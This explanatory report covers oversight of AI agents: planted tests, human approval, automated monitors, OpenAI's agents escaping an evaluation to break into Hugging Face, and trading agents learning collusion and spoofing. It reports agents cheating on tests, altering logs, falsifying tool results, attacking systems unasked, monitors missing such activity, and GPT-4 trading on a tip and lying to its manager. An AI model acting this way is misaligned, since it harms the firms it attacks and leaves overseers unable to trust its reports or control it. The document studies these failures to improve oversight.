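The retailer can measure its own clerks' detection rate by planting bad claims in their queue. The payment tool has to refuse these claims even if a clerk approves them. If the clerks catch 80 out of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Planting 100 claims takes 50 working days at two a day, or a week at 20 a day, but at the faster rate the clerks see twice as many bad claims as usual, which may make them more alert.

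Airports plant test cases too, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Their screening machines project images of weapons into passengers' bags, and a screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. In laboratory searches, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that planted targets improved detection mainly of real targets that resembled them (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A retailer that plants only forged receipts may therefore find that its clerks score well on the tests but are no better at spotting a stolen account. It should keep planting copies of mistakes the agent has actually made, and vary the kinds.

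Later audits can catch the kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. A senior clerk rechecks a random sample of approved refunds, with enough time to review each one and without seeing the agent's reasons. Audits are slow when errors are rare. If 0.3% of approved refunds are wrong, checking 1,000 of them will turn up about three.

### When approval protects and when it shifts blame

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second system's reviewer is tired by the three-hundredth routine approval and likely to approve a malicious action, though most people would call that system safer. Human attention is limited, so the firm has to decide where to use it.

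Approval is most useful when there are few actions to review, a mistake would be serious, and the reviewer can check the facts independently. Suppose 40 claims a day exceed $200. A clerk could check whether the warehouse received the goods for each one, which at five minutes per claim would take 3 hours 20 minutes. Adding the daily sample of 100 smaller refunds brings the total to under seven hours, instead of 17. Agents that do other work may have even fewer dangerous actions to review. In its autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took appeared irreversible, though Claude made that estimate too. The company is moving users to automatic checks but still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

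With so few cases, the retailer can have the clerk decide each one before seeing the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Explanations from the AI reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, and can otherwise increase it. A tracking number that the clerk can look up is therefore more useful than a paragraph on why the claim seems genuine.

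Approval mainly shifts blame to a clerk who has 30 seconds to decide, sees only the agent's summary and must meet a quota, but signs for the result. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms similarly concluded that such oversight often produces compliance on paper and leaves the approver to take the blame. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that giving a user final approval doesn't make that user meaningfully responsible, since people can approve work they don't understand well enough to judge.

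If clerks catch only one in seven bad refunds planted to test them, blaming the clerk who approved the latest bad refund will not help. The manager who set the pace of review and designed the approval screen can change both, or can stop counting approvals as a safeguard and lower the daily refund cap instead.

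## Automated monitoring of the system at work

A clerk who checks the 40 largest refunds and a sample of 100 others sees 7% of the 2,000 requests the agent handles in a day, while software can inspect all of them. An automated monitor is a program that reads the agent's actions, or the records of them, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Fatigue doesn't affect it, but people still have to deal with its alerts, and they soon stop looking carefully if most of those are false.

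### What to record

To be able to reconstruct a case later, the retailer needs to record, for each request, the customer's message and everything else the model received, each tool call and its result, the credential and permission the agent used, and the versions of the model and instructions that were running. If the agent pays a bad refund, the inputs show whether somebody planted an instruction in the order notes. The tool's result shows whether the agent ignored a "payment failed" message or never got one. The version number lets the retailer find every other case that the same faulty version handled. Some developers also supply the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which is useful but not conclusive evidence of why it acted.

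The code that runs the tools should write this log, and the retailer should store it where the agent has no credentials. Otherwise a fault or an attack that affects the agent can also damage the log. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents altered some logs within their reach when they broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but that investigators did not see them change the source record of their transcripts. METR's full report under the same title (2026) nevertheless found some falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. The retailer should therefore compare its log with a record that somebody else keeps, such as the payment provider's list of payments.

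### Rules, anomaly detection and a second model

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule. The retailer might ask for an alert whenever the agent refunds an order twice or sends money to a card the customer didn't use for the purchase. Like the fixed checks used in testing, a rule costs little to run and is consistent, but it catches only problems that somebody foresaw.

Anomaly detection compares current activity with the usual pattern. If refunds for one brand of headphones triple overnight, it can raise an alert even though nobody wrote a rule about headphones. But it can also raise an alert when the unusual activity is harmless, as when the retailer recalls a kettle. And it may miss a long-standing error: if the agent has wrongly refused gift-card claims since its first day, those refusals are part of the normal pattern.

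A second AI model can read the whole conversation, as a model grader does in testing. It might detect that the agent talked a customer out of a valid claim, a problem that would be hard to define in a rule. But it makes the same kinds of mistakes as model graders, and an attacker's text can mislead both it and the agent.

Elastic Security Labs' *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* describes how Elastic, a software company, combines these methods on its own security desk. Fixed database queries close the obvious false alarms, and AI agents investigate the rest before an analyst opens the case. Elastic aims to use a query wherever one can settle the matter, because a language model is slower, costs more, may answer differently next time and can be manipulated by injected instructions. The company reports that an investigation that used to take a person 30 minutes now takes under three. However,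 Elastic sells the software, and the figure doesn't measure how often the agents reach the right verdict.

Any monitor that judges one event at a time can miss a pattern. SANS's *SEC536*, a page from a security training organisation, notes that the early probing in the July intrusion appeared as a series of signals, each too weak for anyone to have escalated it. At the retailer, the equivalent might be five $90 refunds to five customers who share a delivery address. Each refund looks ordinary, so the monitor has to group them by address to detect the pattern.

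### Blocking an action or raising an alert

A monitor can act as a gate, checking an action before it takes effect, or it can inspect the record afterwards and alert someone. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so only a gate could have stopped it. An alert may be enough when the damage is slower or reversible.

OpenAI uses both. Its coding product has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions and aim to notify staff within 30 minutes. The retailer's agent would handle about 100 requests in that time, so at the $500 limit it could pay out $50,000 before anybody looked at the alert.

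If a gate wrongly stops 1% of good refunds, about 20 honest customers a day have to wait, whereas the same false alarms from a monitor that only sends alerts take up a clerk's time. A gate also has to decide quickly, on the evidence available at that moment, so it can't take into account four more claims that will arrive from the same address in the afternoon. Speed has limited OpenAI's monitoring too. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, shorter delays could eventually let the company's internal monitor check actions before agents take them.

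As an intermediate option for refunds, the retailer can let the agent approve payments immediately but hold the money until the end of the day. This gives the monitor several hours to read each case and compare it with others. Most customers wouldn't notice, since card refunds often take days to arrive anyway.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a firm runs a million agent sessions and 100 of them are bad. Its monitor has a detection rate of 95%, so it catches 95 of the bad sessions and misses five. Even with a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. The firm gets about 1,095 alerts, of which 95, or roughly one in twelve, are real.

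In general, if b is the share of sessions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 180 hours |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 32 hours |

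At a 1% false alarm rate, fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Reviewers who see so few real cases are in the same position as the people who searched images for rare targets, and will probably miss some of the 95 real cases the monitor flags.

Better detection does little to help with this. A monitor that caught all 100 bad sessions would add five real alerts and leave the false ones unchanged. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would save about 150 hours of work in the middle row. The firm can also add a second check. If that check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, the 1,095 alerts fall to about 190, and nearly half are real. But the two stages together miss ten bad sessions instead of five.

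The same monitor works much better on common failures. Of the retailer's 2,000 daily refunds, 20 are bad. With a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor would raise about 39 alerts a day, and half would be real. On the million sessions above, a monitor that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time, so the retailer can learn little from a supplier's claim that its monitor is "99% accurate" until it knows how rare the failures are.

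Too many false alarms can make a working monitor useless. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently sent a red team, staff who act as attackers, against two organisations at the same time using the same methods. *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that staff at one organisation spotted the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alerts hid the real ones and nobody responded. The red team eventually read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed. Two organisations are too few to isolate the effect of false alarms. The quick response was also not enough to stop the red team, which took over the main network at both organisations.

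### What silence proves

A month without alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught something. The 3/n rule applies to silent sessions as it does to clean tests, with the limit rising as the detection rate d falls:

upper limit on the failure rate = 3 / (n × d)

If a monitor that detects 95% of bad sessions raises no alerts in a million sessions, the firm can estimate an upper limit of about 3 bad sessions per million. The limit rises to 30 per million if the monitor detects 10% of bad sessions, and to 300 if it detects 1%. If the firm doesn't know the detection rate, it can't calculate a limit.

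A complete absence of alerts may be a bad sign. A monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate should raise about 1,000 false alerts in a million sessions. If it raises none, somebody has probably disconnected it or routed its alerts to an inbox that nobody reads.

The retailer can guard against both problems by planting bad sessions, as it does to test its clerks. Planting one a day tests whether alerts still arrive, and planting a few hundred varied ones lets the retailer estimate the detection rate for the kinds of failure it planted.

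### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. It said the system covered 99.9% of this internal traffic. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from exercises in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. None of the real sessions reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and grave cases such as coherent scheming.

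There were a thousand alerts in at least ten million sessions. Even if every alert had been false, the false alarm rate at that level would be at most 0.01%, much lower than that of the monitor in the middle row of the table. OpenAI has shown that a large firm can monitor nearly everything its coding agents do without giving its reviewers more alerts than they can handle.

The alert count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed. The closest thing to a measure of that is OpenAI's statement that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, the monitor's detection rate for such cases is probably at least 74%, and if there were a hundred, at least 97%. But employees noticed all of these incidents, so we can infer little from them about behaviour that is hard for a person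 to notice, which is the kind that the absence of top-level alerts concerns.

The 0.1% of traffic that the monitoring does not cover also matters more than its size suggests. If traffic is spread evenly over sessions, 0.1% of ten million sessions is 10,000 unread sessions. OpenAI attributed the gap mainly to bespoke and local setups, so experience with the other 99.9% is a weaker guide to what happens there.

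### A model judging its own kind

OpenAI was using its most capable model to monitor agents that ran on similar models. If these models began to pursue their own aims, the monitor might not report the agents. OpenAI monitors its agents because it doesn't fully trust the models they run on, so it seems odd to rely on a similar model to monitor them.

A member of the OpenAI team has answered that the strongest models are the best monitors for now, and that several models, including older ones, check every session. The misbehaviour the team had seen came mostly from agents too intent on completing a task or appearing to complete it. Such an agent has no obvious reason to hide misbehaviour in a session other than its own.

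This reply is fair but partly circular, because OpenAI learned much of what it knows about its agents' motives from those same monitors. Older models help only to the extent that they fail in different ways. Models can make the same mistakes without colluding, as the graders used in testing did.

Shared mistakes are also the more likely problem for the retailer. If its agent reads "unopened" in the refund policy to include a box with a broken seal, a monitor built on the same model and given the same policy will probably make the same mistake. The retailer can use another developer's model for the monitor, leave decisions about money to fixed rules, and have a senior clerk read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert. But it still needs models if it wants every session read. Even METR's investigators had to leave much of their analysis of the July intrusion to what METR calls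 "often-unreliable AI agents", because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. Some of its tasks may be impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat instead. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, which no person had told them to carry out.

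OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products to measure the models' full ability, as it explained when it disclosed the incident (OpenAI, 2026). The dates below come mainly from its later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant it was |
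| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's research environment | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI closed the known gaps and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again by a new route | Nobody at OpenAI recognised it |
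| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | It did not know whose agents they were |
| 19 July | An alert fired about agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials | Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible |

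OpenAI told the public the next day. On 17 July, three days before making the connection, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face detected the attack sooner than OpenAI did. The agents first extracted information from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on the afternoon of Monday 13 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came six days after that, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to learn what its agents had done.

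Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first account of its breach, says the breach was found when an anomaly-detection system connected several signals. The system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. The company later published a timeline. According to noze's reading of it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of security had produced signals, but nobody raised their severity or connected them while the attack was under way. The two accounts could both be true if the system connected the signals late. The attack also ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

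According to the timeline summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its logs and concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. AI models analysed the logs in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. The first models it tried, through commercial services, refused because the logs were full of attack commands, so it had to switch to a model running on its own machines. A firm that plans to analyse its logs with a commercially hosted model should find out before an incident whether the model will do it.

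OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which it had described in March, did not run on these tests, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The monitoring programme had concentrated on internal coding and also covered many training runs, but it did not cover these evaluations. The March figures were therefore not wrong, but anyone who took them as evidence about OpenAI's agents in general would have been badly misled.

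OpenAI says that the monitors it runs today would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. In one passage OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. But OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, by which time it had used what it learned to improve how well its monitors detected this behaviour in retrospective reviews. The estimate is also OpenAI's alone, since METR's investigation did not cover safeguards.

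Paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had acted on it. The staff who received the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, correctly identified the test causing the trouble but let it continue. A test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert about it is easy to dismiss. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is practical only if a firm's monitor raises few false alarms.

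Outsiders have since found activity that OpenAI had missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, traced probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May. He found that the agents had taken over two user accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers, though there was no evidence that they got in. OpenAI says it had disclosed the May event, but the researchers think the probing went further than OpenAI reported. In another case, involving the public software library RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff did not learn that its AI was responsible until an outside group found the activity.

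For nearly two months before the breach, OpenAI's lack of known incidents at Hugging Face was weak evidence that none had occurred. The retailer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. It may monitor the live refund agent closely but leave the test copy unwatched because no customer's money is at stake there. But staff use the test copy to give the agent hostile instructions and try out unapproved versions, so it needs a monitor too, as does any tool that connects it to the outside world.

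## How trading agents come to collude or manipulate prices

A trading agent's behaviour depends partly on other firms' agents, whose records its owner can't see, whereas a refund agent's mistakes come mostly from its own model, instructions and tools. In several simulations, agents have learned to keep their profits above the competitive level, or to mislead other traders, without being told to and without exchanging messages.

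Most exchanges match trades through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. If the highest offer to buy a share is $99.98 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.02, someone who wants to trade immediately can sell at $99.98 or buy at $100.02. Market makers post offers on both sides and earn the four-cent gap, called the spread. They lose money to informed traders, who know something about the share's value that the price doesn't yet reflect. The spread compensates market makers for that risk, as Aldridge explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Informed traders try to hide their orders among those of people trading for other reasons, because a large order moves the price against them and reveals their information.

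### How a trading agent chooses its orders

A fixed algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as "sell 1,000 shares every five minutes unless the price falls below $99". If it does something improper, a reviewer can look for the cause in its code. A reinforcement-learning trader has no written strategy. It tries different orders and repeats those that advance its goal, usually profit. A language-model agent receives a description of the market and its task, and replies with an order. Its owner can read the instructions, but they don't determine what it will do. A firm can also train a language model by reinforcement learning.

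Much of the research on collusion uses a simple kind of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning what it can observe (such as the last price), and a column for each action, such as an order size. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates how much profit will follow, now and later, from taking that action in that state. After each trade, the agent updates one entry:

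new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to its latest experience. The discount factor ρ, also between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned next period. The last term credits the order for the opportunities it leads to. If a large order earns a lot today but leads to a state where every option pays badly, the agent lowers its estimate of that order's value.

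Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95 and the old estimate for an order is 100. The order earns 12, and the best estimate in the next state is 110. The experience is therefore worth 12 + 0.95 × 110 = 116.5, and the new estimate is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 116.5, or about 100.2. Learning takes many trades because each one changes the table only slightly.

The agent usually picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to find out whether something else works better. It does this less often as training goes on. Other traders don't appear in the formula, and their behaviour affects the agent only through the profits and prices it observes.

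### How collusion can last without an agreement

Tacit collusion means keeping profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The difficulty is that each trader could earn more for a while by breaking ranks. Suppose two traders each earn 15 per period while both hold back. One that deviates earns 20 once, but the other then trades aggressively, and both earn 10 in every later period. If δ is the discount factor, holding back pays when

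15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 10δ / (1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.5

At δ = 0.5, holding back and deviating are each worth 30. At δ = 0.95, holding back is worth 300 and deviating only 210. The punishment doesn't have to last forever to deter deviation. At δ = 0.95, one period costs the deviator 4.75, slightly less than the 5 it gained, but two periods cost about 9.3.

Traders on an exchange usually can't see who placed which order, so colluding traders have to infer from the price whether one of them has broken the arrangement. Economists have long known that a price trigger can sustain collusion. The colluders hold back until the price moves further than the news justifies, then trade aggressively for a while. But if many other people trade at random, the price often jumps even when every colluder is holding back, and the trigger becomes useless.

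To measure how close an outcome comes to that of a cartel, researchers use a collusion index:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The collusion index is 0 under full competition and 1 when the traders earn as much as a cartel. In a standard market model with two informed traders, a cartel earns only an eighth more than competitors do. If each trader would earn 100 under competition and 112.5 in a cartel, a trader that earns 109.4 has an index of 9.4 / 12.5, or about 0.75. A high index can therefore reflect a small gain, in this case about 9% more profit than under competition. The index also doesn't show what keeps profits up.

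### Two ways to reach cartel-like profits

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning traders would learn to collude on their own. In each period of their simulation, traders buy and sell a new asset that pays out at the end of the period. Two Q-learning traders know the exact payout in advance and choose among 15 order sizes. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the Q-learners and noise traders, then sets a price that tries to avoid both pricing errors and a large inventory.

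Each Q-learner observes only the current payout, the previous payout and the previous price. The researchers ran each version of the market 1,000 times and continued each run until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods. That took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the conditions.

If the two traders compete, each places large orders based on its information, which pushes the price towards the true payout and reduces both traders' profits. A cartel would place smaller orders. When there was little random trading, the Q-learners scored about 0.75 on the collusion index and earned profits about 10% above the competitive level.

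Dou and colleagues then disturbed the trained agents to find out why they were holding back. A tiny unexpected price movement had no effect on average. After a larger one, both agents ordered aggressively in the next period and then gradually returned to normal. Their response was similar whether the movement was moderate or very large. When the researchers forced one agent to order more for a single period, it gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the agents could no longer observe the previous price, the collusion index dropped to zero. These results are good evidence that a price trigger sustained the profits.

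The traders could learn this without any reasoning about punishment. Early on, rivals order at random, so large orders earn well. Once both traders favour large orders, those orders earn little, and the traders' estimates of their value slowly fall. Through occasional random trials, the traders then learn that small orders earn more when the previous price moved only moderately. If both order little, the price stays moderate and the pattern repeats. After a large price movement, a large order is still the best choice in the table, and placing it acts as the punishment.

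When there is a great deal of random trading, a trader can infer little from the price about what the other trader did, and price triggers disappear. Profits still stay high, because bad luck leads traders to abandon large orders more often than they should. If a trader places a large buy order just as the noise traders also happen to buy, the price jumps and the trader takes a heavy loss. Its profit estimate for large orders then drops so far that the trader rarely tries them again. A lucky gain distorts its estimates only briefly, because the trader repeats the order and soon learns what that order usually earns. Two traders with the same bias end up ordering as little as colluders would.

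| | Little random trading | A great deal of random trading |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps orders small | Punishment after large price movements | Bad luck that makes large orders look worse than they are |
| If one trader orders more | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other trader doesn't react |
| If random trading increases | Collusion weakens | The bias grows |
| If traders value future profits more | Collusion strengthens | Little changes |

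Between these extremes, the collusion index is lower. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the middle range as free of collusion, but the average index in the paper itself stays above zero throughout. If few investors ignore the news, the learning bias takes over at any level of random trading.

In both cases, other traders get a worse market. As the Q-learners' profits rise further above the competitive level, an order of a given size moves the price more, and prices reflect the true payout less accurately. With little random trading, each Q-learner earned about 54, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Most of that loss would also occur under competition, because informed traders would still profit from their information. If the Q-learners' profits were 10% above the competitive level, collusion would account for only about 10 of the 108. Adding competitors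 helps, with the index falling as the number of Q-learners rises towards nine.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. That is reasonable as a point about the word's ordinary meaning. His objection doesn't affect the finding that investors lose more, but the mechanism does matter, and Dou and colleagues concede that some economists wouldn't count the learning bias as collusion.

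A firm has a commercial reason to correct an agent with the learning bias, but no such reason to correct one that profits from a price trigger. The biased agent is passing up profit, because it could order more and nobody would respond. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measured that profit with their own Q-learning traders. A one-period deviation earned 23% of a period's competitive profit, and the rival never reacted. A trader that gave no weight to the future, and so could not be deterred by punishment, ordered even less. The bias disappeared when the traders also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

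A remedy for one mechanism can also worsen the other. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity may prevent punishment but increase the learning bias.

### Bubbles, spoofing and other manipulation

Basic Q-learners react to the current state. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the second paper by the same three researchers, gives the traders a planning module that lets them predict how an order now will change the market later. The market also contains investors who buy because the price has been rising. When there are enough of these investors, the planning traders learn to buy heavily together on good news, push the price above the asset's value, and then sell together. They do the opposite on bad news. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, calls the resulting price reversal "crash-like".

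Inflating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than holding back orders. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each trader has a strong reason to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a trader who deviates. The planning traders overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. They profited at the expense of investors who followed the trend, and prices became more volatile.

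An agent can also learn to manipulate prices without colluding. One way is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes two simulation studies in which agents learned to spoof. In one, a model that generates orders learned to spoof and to make its orders look like ordinary market making. In the other, a reinforcement-learning trader whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing whenever it could place and cancel orders.

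Researchers in both programmes also found ways to reduce spoofing. Training the order-generating model against a spoofing detector eventually forced it to act as an honest market maker to avoid detection. Training that discouraged the profit-seeking trader from sequences of actions resembling spoofing significantly reduced them. That training relied on known spoofing strategies, so it may work less well against forms of manipulation that nobody has described.

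Market conditions also affect what an agent can discover. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (July 2026) tested an agent in a simulated market where manipulation could be profitable (*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*). At intermediate volatility, the agent found profitable manipulation from limited data and did better than a conventional method that had the correct market model but had to estimate its parameters. The conventional method did better at low volatility, and neither succeeded at high volatility. The agent was rewarded for profit and was not instructed to manipulate prices. A firm sets the same goal if it trains a trading agent to maximise profit and leaves out the rules.

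### How far the simulations apply to real markets

In workshop slides discussing the collusion paper, Yang (2025) asked whether real traders would train an algorithm for so long, and whether they would have enough observations to do it. If each period lasted one second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of American trading days, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Market conditions would change many times before the algorithm finished learning.

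Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them, so the long training need not happen in a real market. This addresses how long the agents train, but not which opponents they train against. In the experiments, the two traders learned against each other throughout. Rival firms would normally train their agents separately, so the agents would meet only after learning strategies against other opponents.

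Newer agents can learn punishment much faster, at least in an easy market. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of deep-learning agents, which use neural networks instead of a table. Each agent had to sell 100 units over ten periods, and selling faster lowered the price for both. Training took 40,000 rounds, or 400,000 trading periods, which is about 17 trading days at one period per second. All ten pairs ended with lower costs than competition would produce.

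The researchers then forced one agent to begin with a sale taken from a strategy that would have paid if its opponent hadn't reacted. Once the sale affected the price, the opponent sold faster. In all ten pairs, whichever agent deviated, this cost the deviator more than it had gained. The opponent could have earned more by responding less harshly. But the simulation had two agents and almost no random price movement, so each could infer what the other had done from any unexpected change in price, which is much harder to do with real prices.

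Other work reports competition. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, trained several market-making agents and found that one of them captured orders aggressively and narrowed the average spread. That agent's reward was the negative of its rival's, so it had no reason to cooperate. The researchers also trained the competing agents against a market maker whose fixed strategy meant it could not learn to retaliate. The price the agents observed moved independently of their quotes, so they could not infer a rival's behaviour from it. The study shows that a designer can make agents compete, but it was a weak test of whether profit-seeking agents would learn to collude.

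Goldstein argues that experiments on trading algorithms raise few worries about real-world validity because, while people may behave differently in a laboratory, algorithms can't tell an experiment from a market. This is true of a Q-learner, whose table records prices and payouts but not whether it is being tested, but much less true of language models, which can often distinguish test transcripts from real conversations.

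The argument also leaves out the market around the algorithm. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, the same learning rules led to collusion sustained by punishment, collusion caused by bias, or much weaker collusion, depending on the amount of random trading. Removing most of the investors who ignored news eliminated the price triggers. Like the test software in OpenAI's replay study, a simulated market that differs from the real one can produce wrong results even if the algorithm behaves as it would in real use. The experiments are strong evidence that collusion and manipulation can happen without instructions, but they tell us little about how often.

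### What language-model agents do

Tran and Yu's study, published in October, is the most direct test of whether language-model agents enforce collusion. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared how its rival behaved in the copy and in the original. They confirmed that the test could detect punishment by instructing some agents to punish.

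Researchers had ten language models, including GPT-5.5, act as traders. In each prompt, they described the market in plain words, showed the last 30 periods and asked for the highest total profit, without mentioning competition or collusion. No model punished a deviation unless the researchers had told it to, and the traders earned competitive profits or less. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

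Several models nevertheless looked like colluders on an index based on order size. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a thin market, which is far more aggressive than competition, and 1.37 in a deep one, which is beyond a full cartel. It placed nearly the same orders in both markets, so they were much too large for the thin one and too small for the deep one. Its orders had nothing to do with its rival, but an investigator who looked only at the deep market might have accused it of collusion.

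When the agents set prices for products, most models again did not punish a rival for cutting its price, but GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full. It still reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning to set prices, and what the models learned depended on the opponent they trained against. A model with 600 million parameters that trained against copies of itself learned a fixed markup and ignored its rival. Against an opponent that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish. Against an opponent that repeatedly undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each of the last two agents with a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the agents trained against the undercutting opponent could enforce those prices,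 in four of nine training runs and only against fairly large cuts.

This partly answers the objection that rival firms train their agents separately. If two firms deploy copies of one model, their agents could end up enforcing high prices on each other even though they never trained together. But the evidence comes from product pricing and very small models. In Tran and Yu's trading market, even the Q-learners mostly showed the learning bias. That result is consistent with Dou and colleagues' theory, in which price triggers only work when some investors ignore news. Tran and Yu's market had no such investors.

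None of this rules out collusion or manipulation by the newest agents. Tran and Yu tested only four models through OpenAI's service, used no elaborate agent software, and warn against treating their results as proof that deployed trading systems are safe. Their one-period test could also have missed a strategy that punished only persistent deviations.

Language-model traders can also break rules without colluding. In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but in most runs it traded on the tip and then gave the manager a different reason for the trade.

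The experiment showed early on that a model could do this without being told to deceive, but GPT-4 is long out of date. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested newer models for covert rule-breaking in a much wider range of scenarios. Training against such behaviour cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. In those experiments, a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, so part of the improvement may come from models recognising the tests. Tran and Yu's traders had no inside tip and no manager to mislead, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.5 would trade on a tip or mislead a manager about it.

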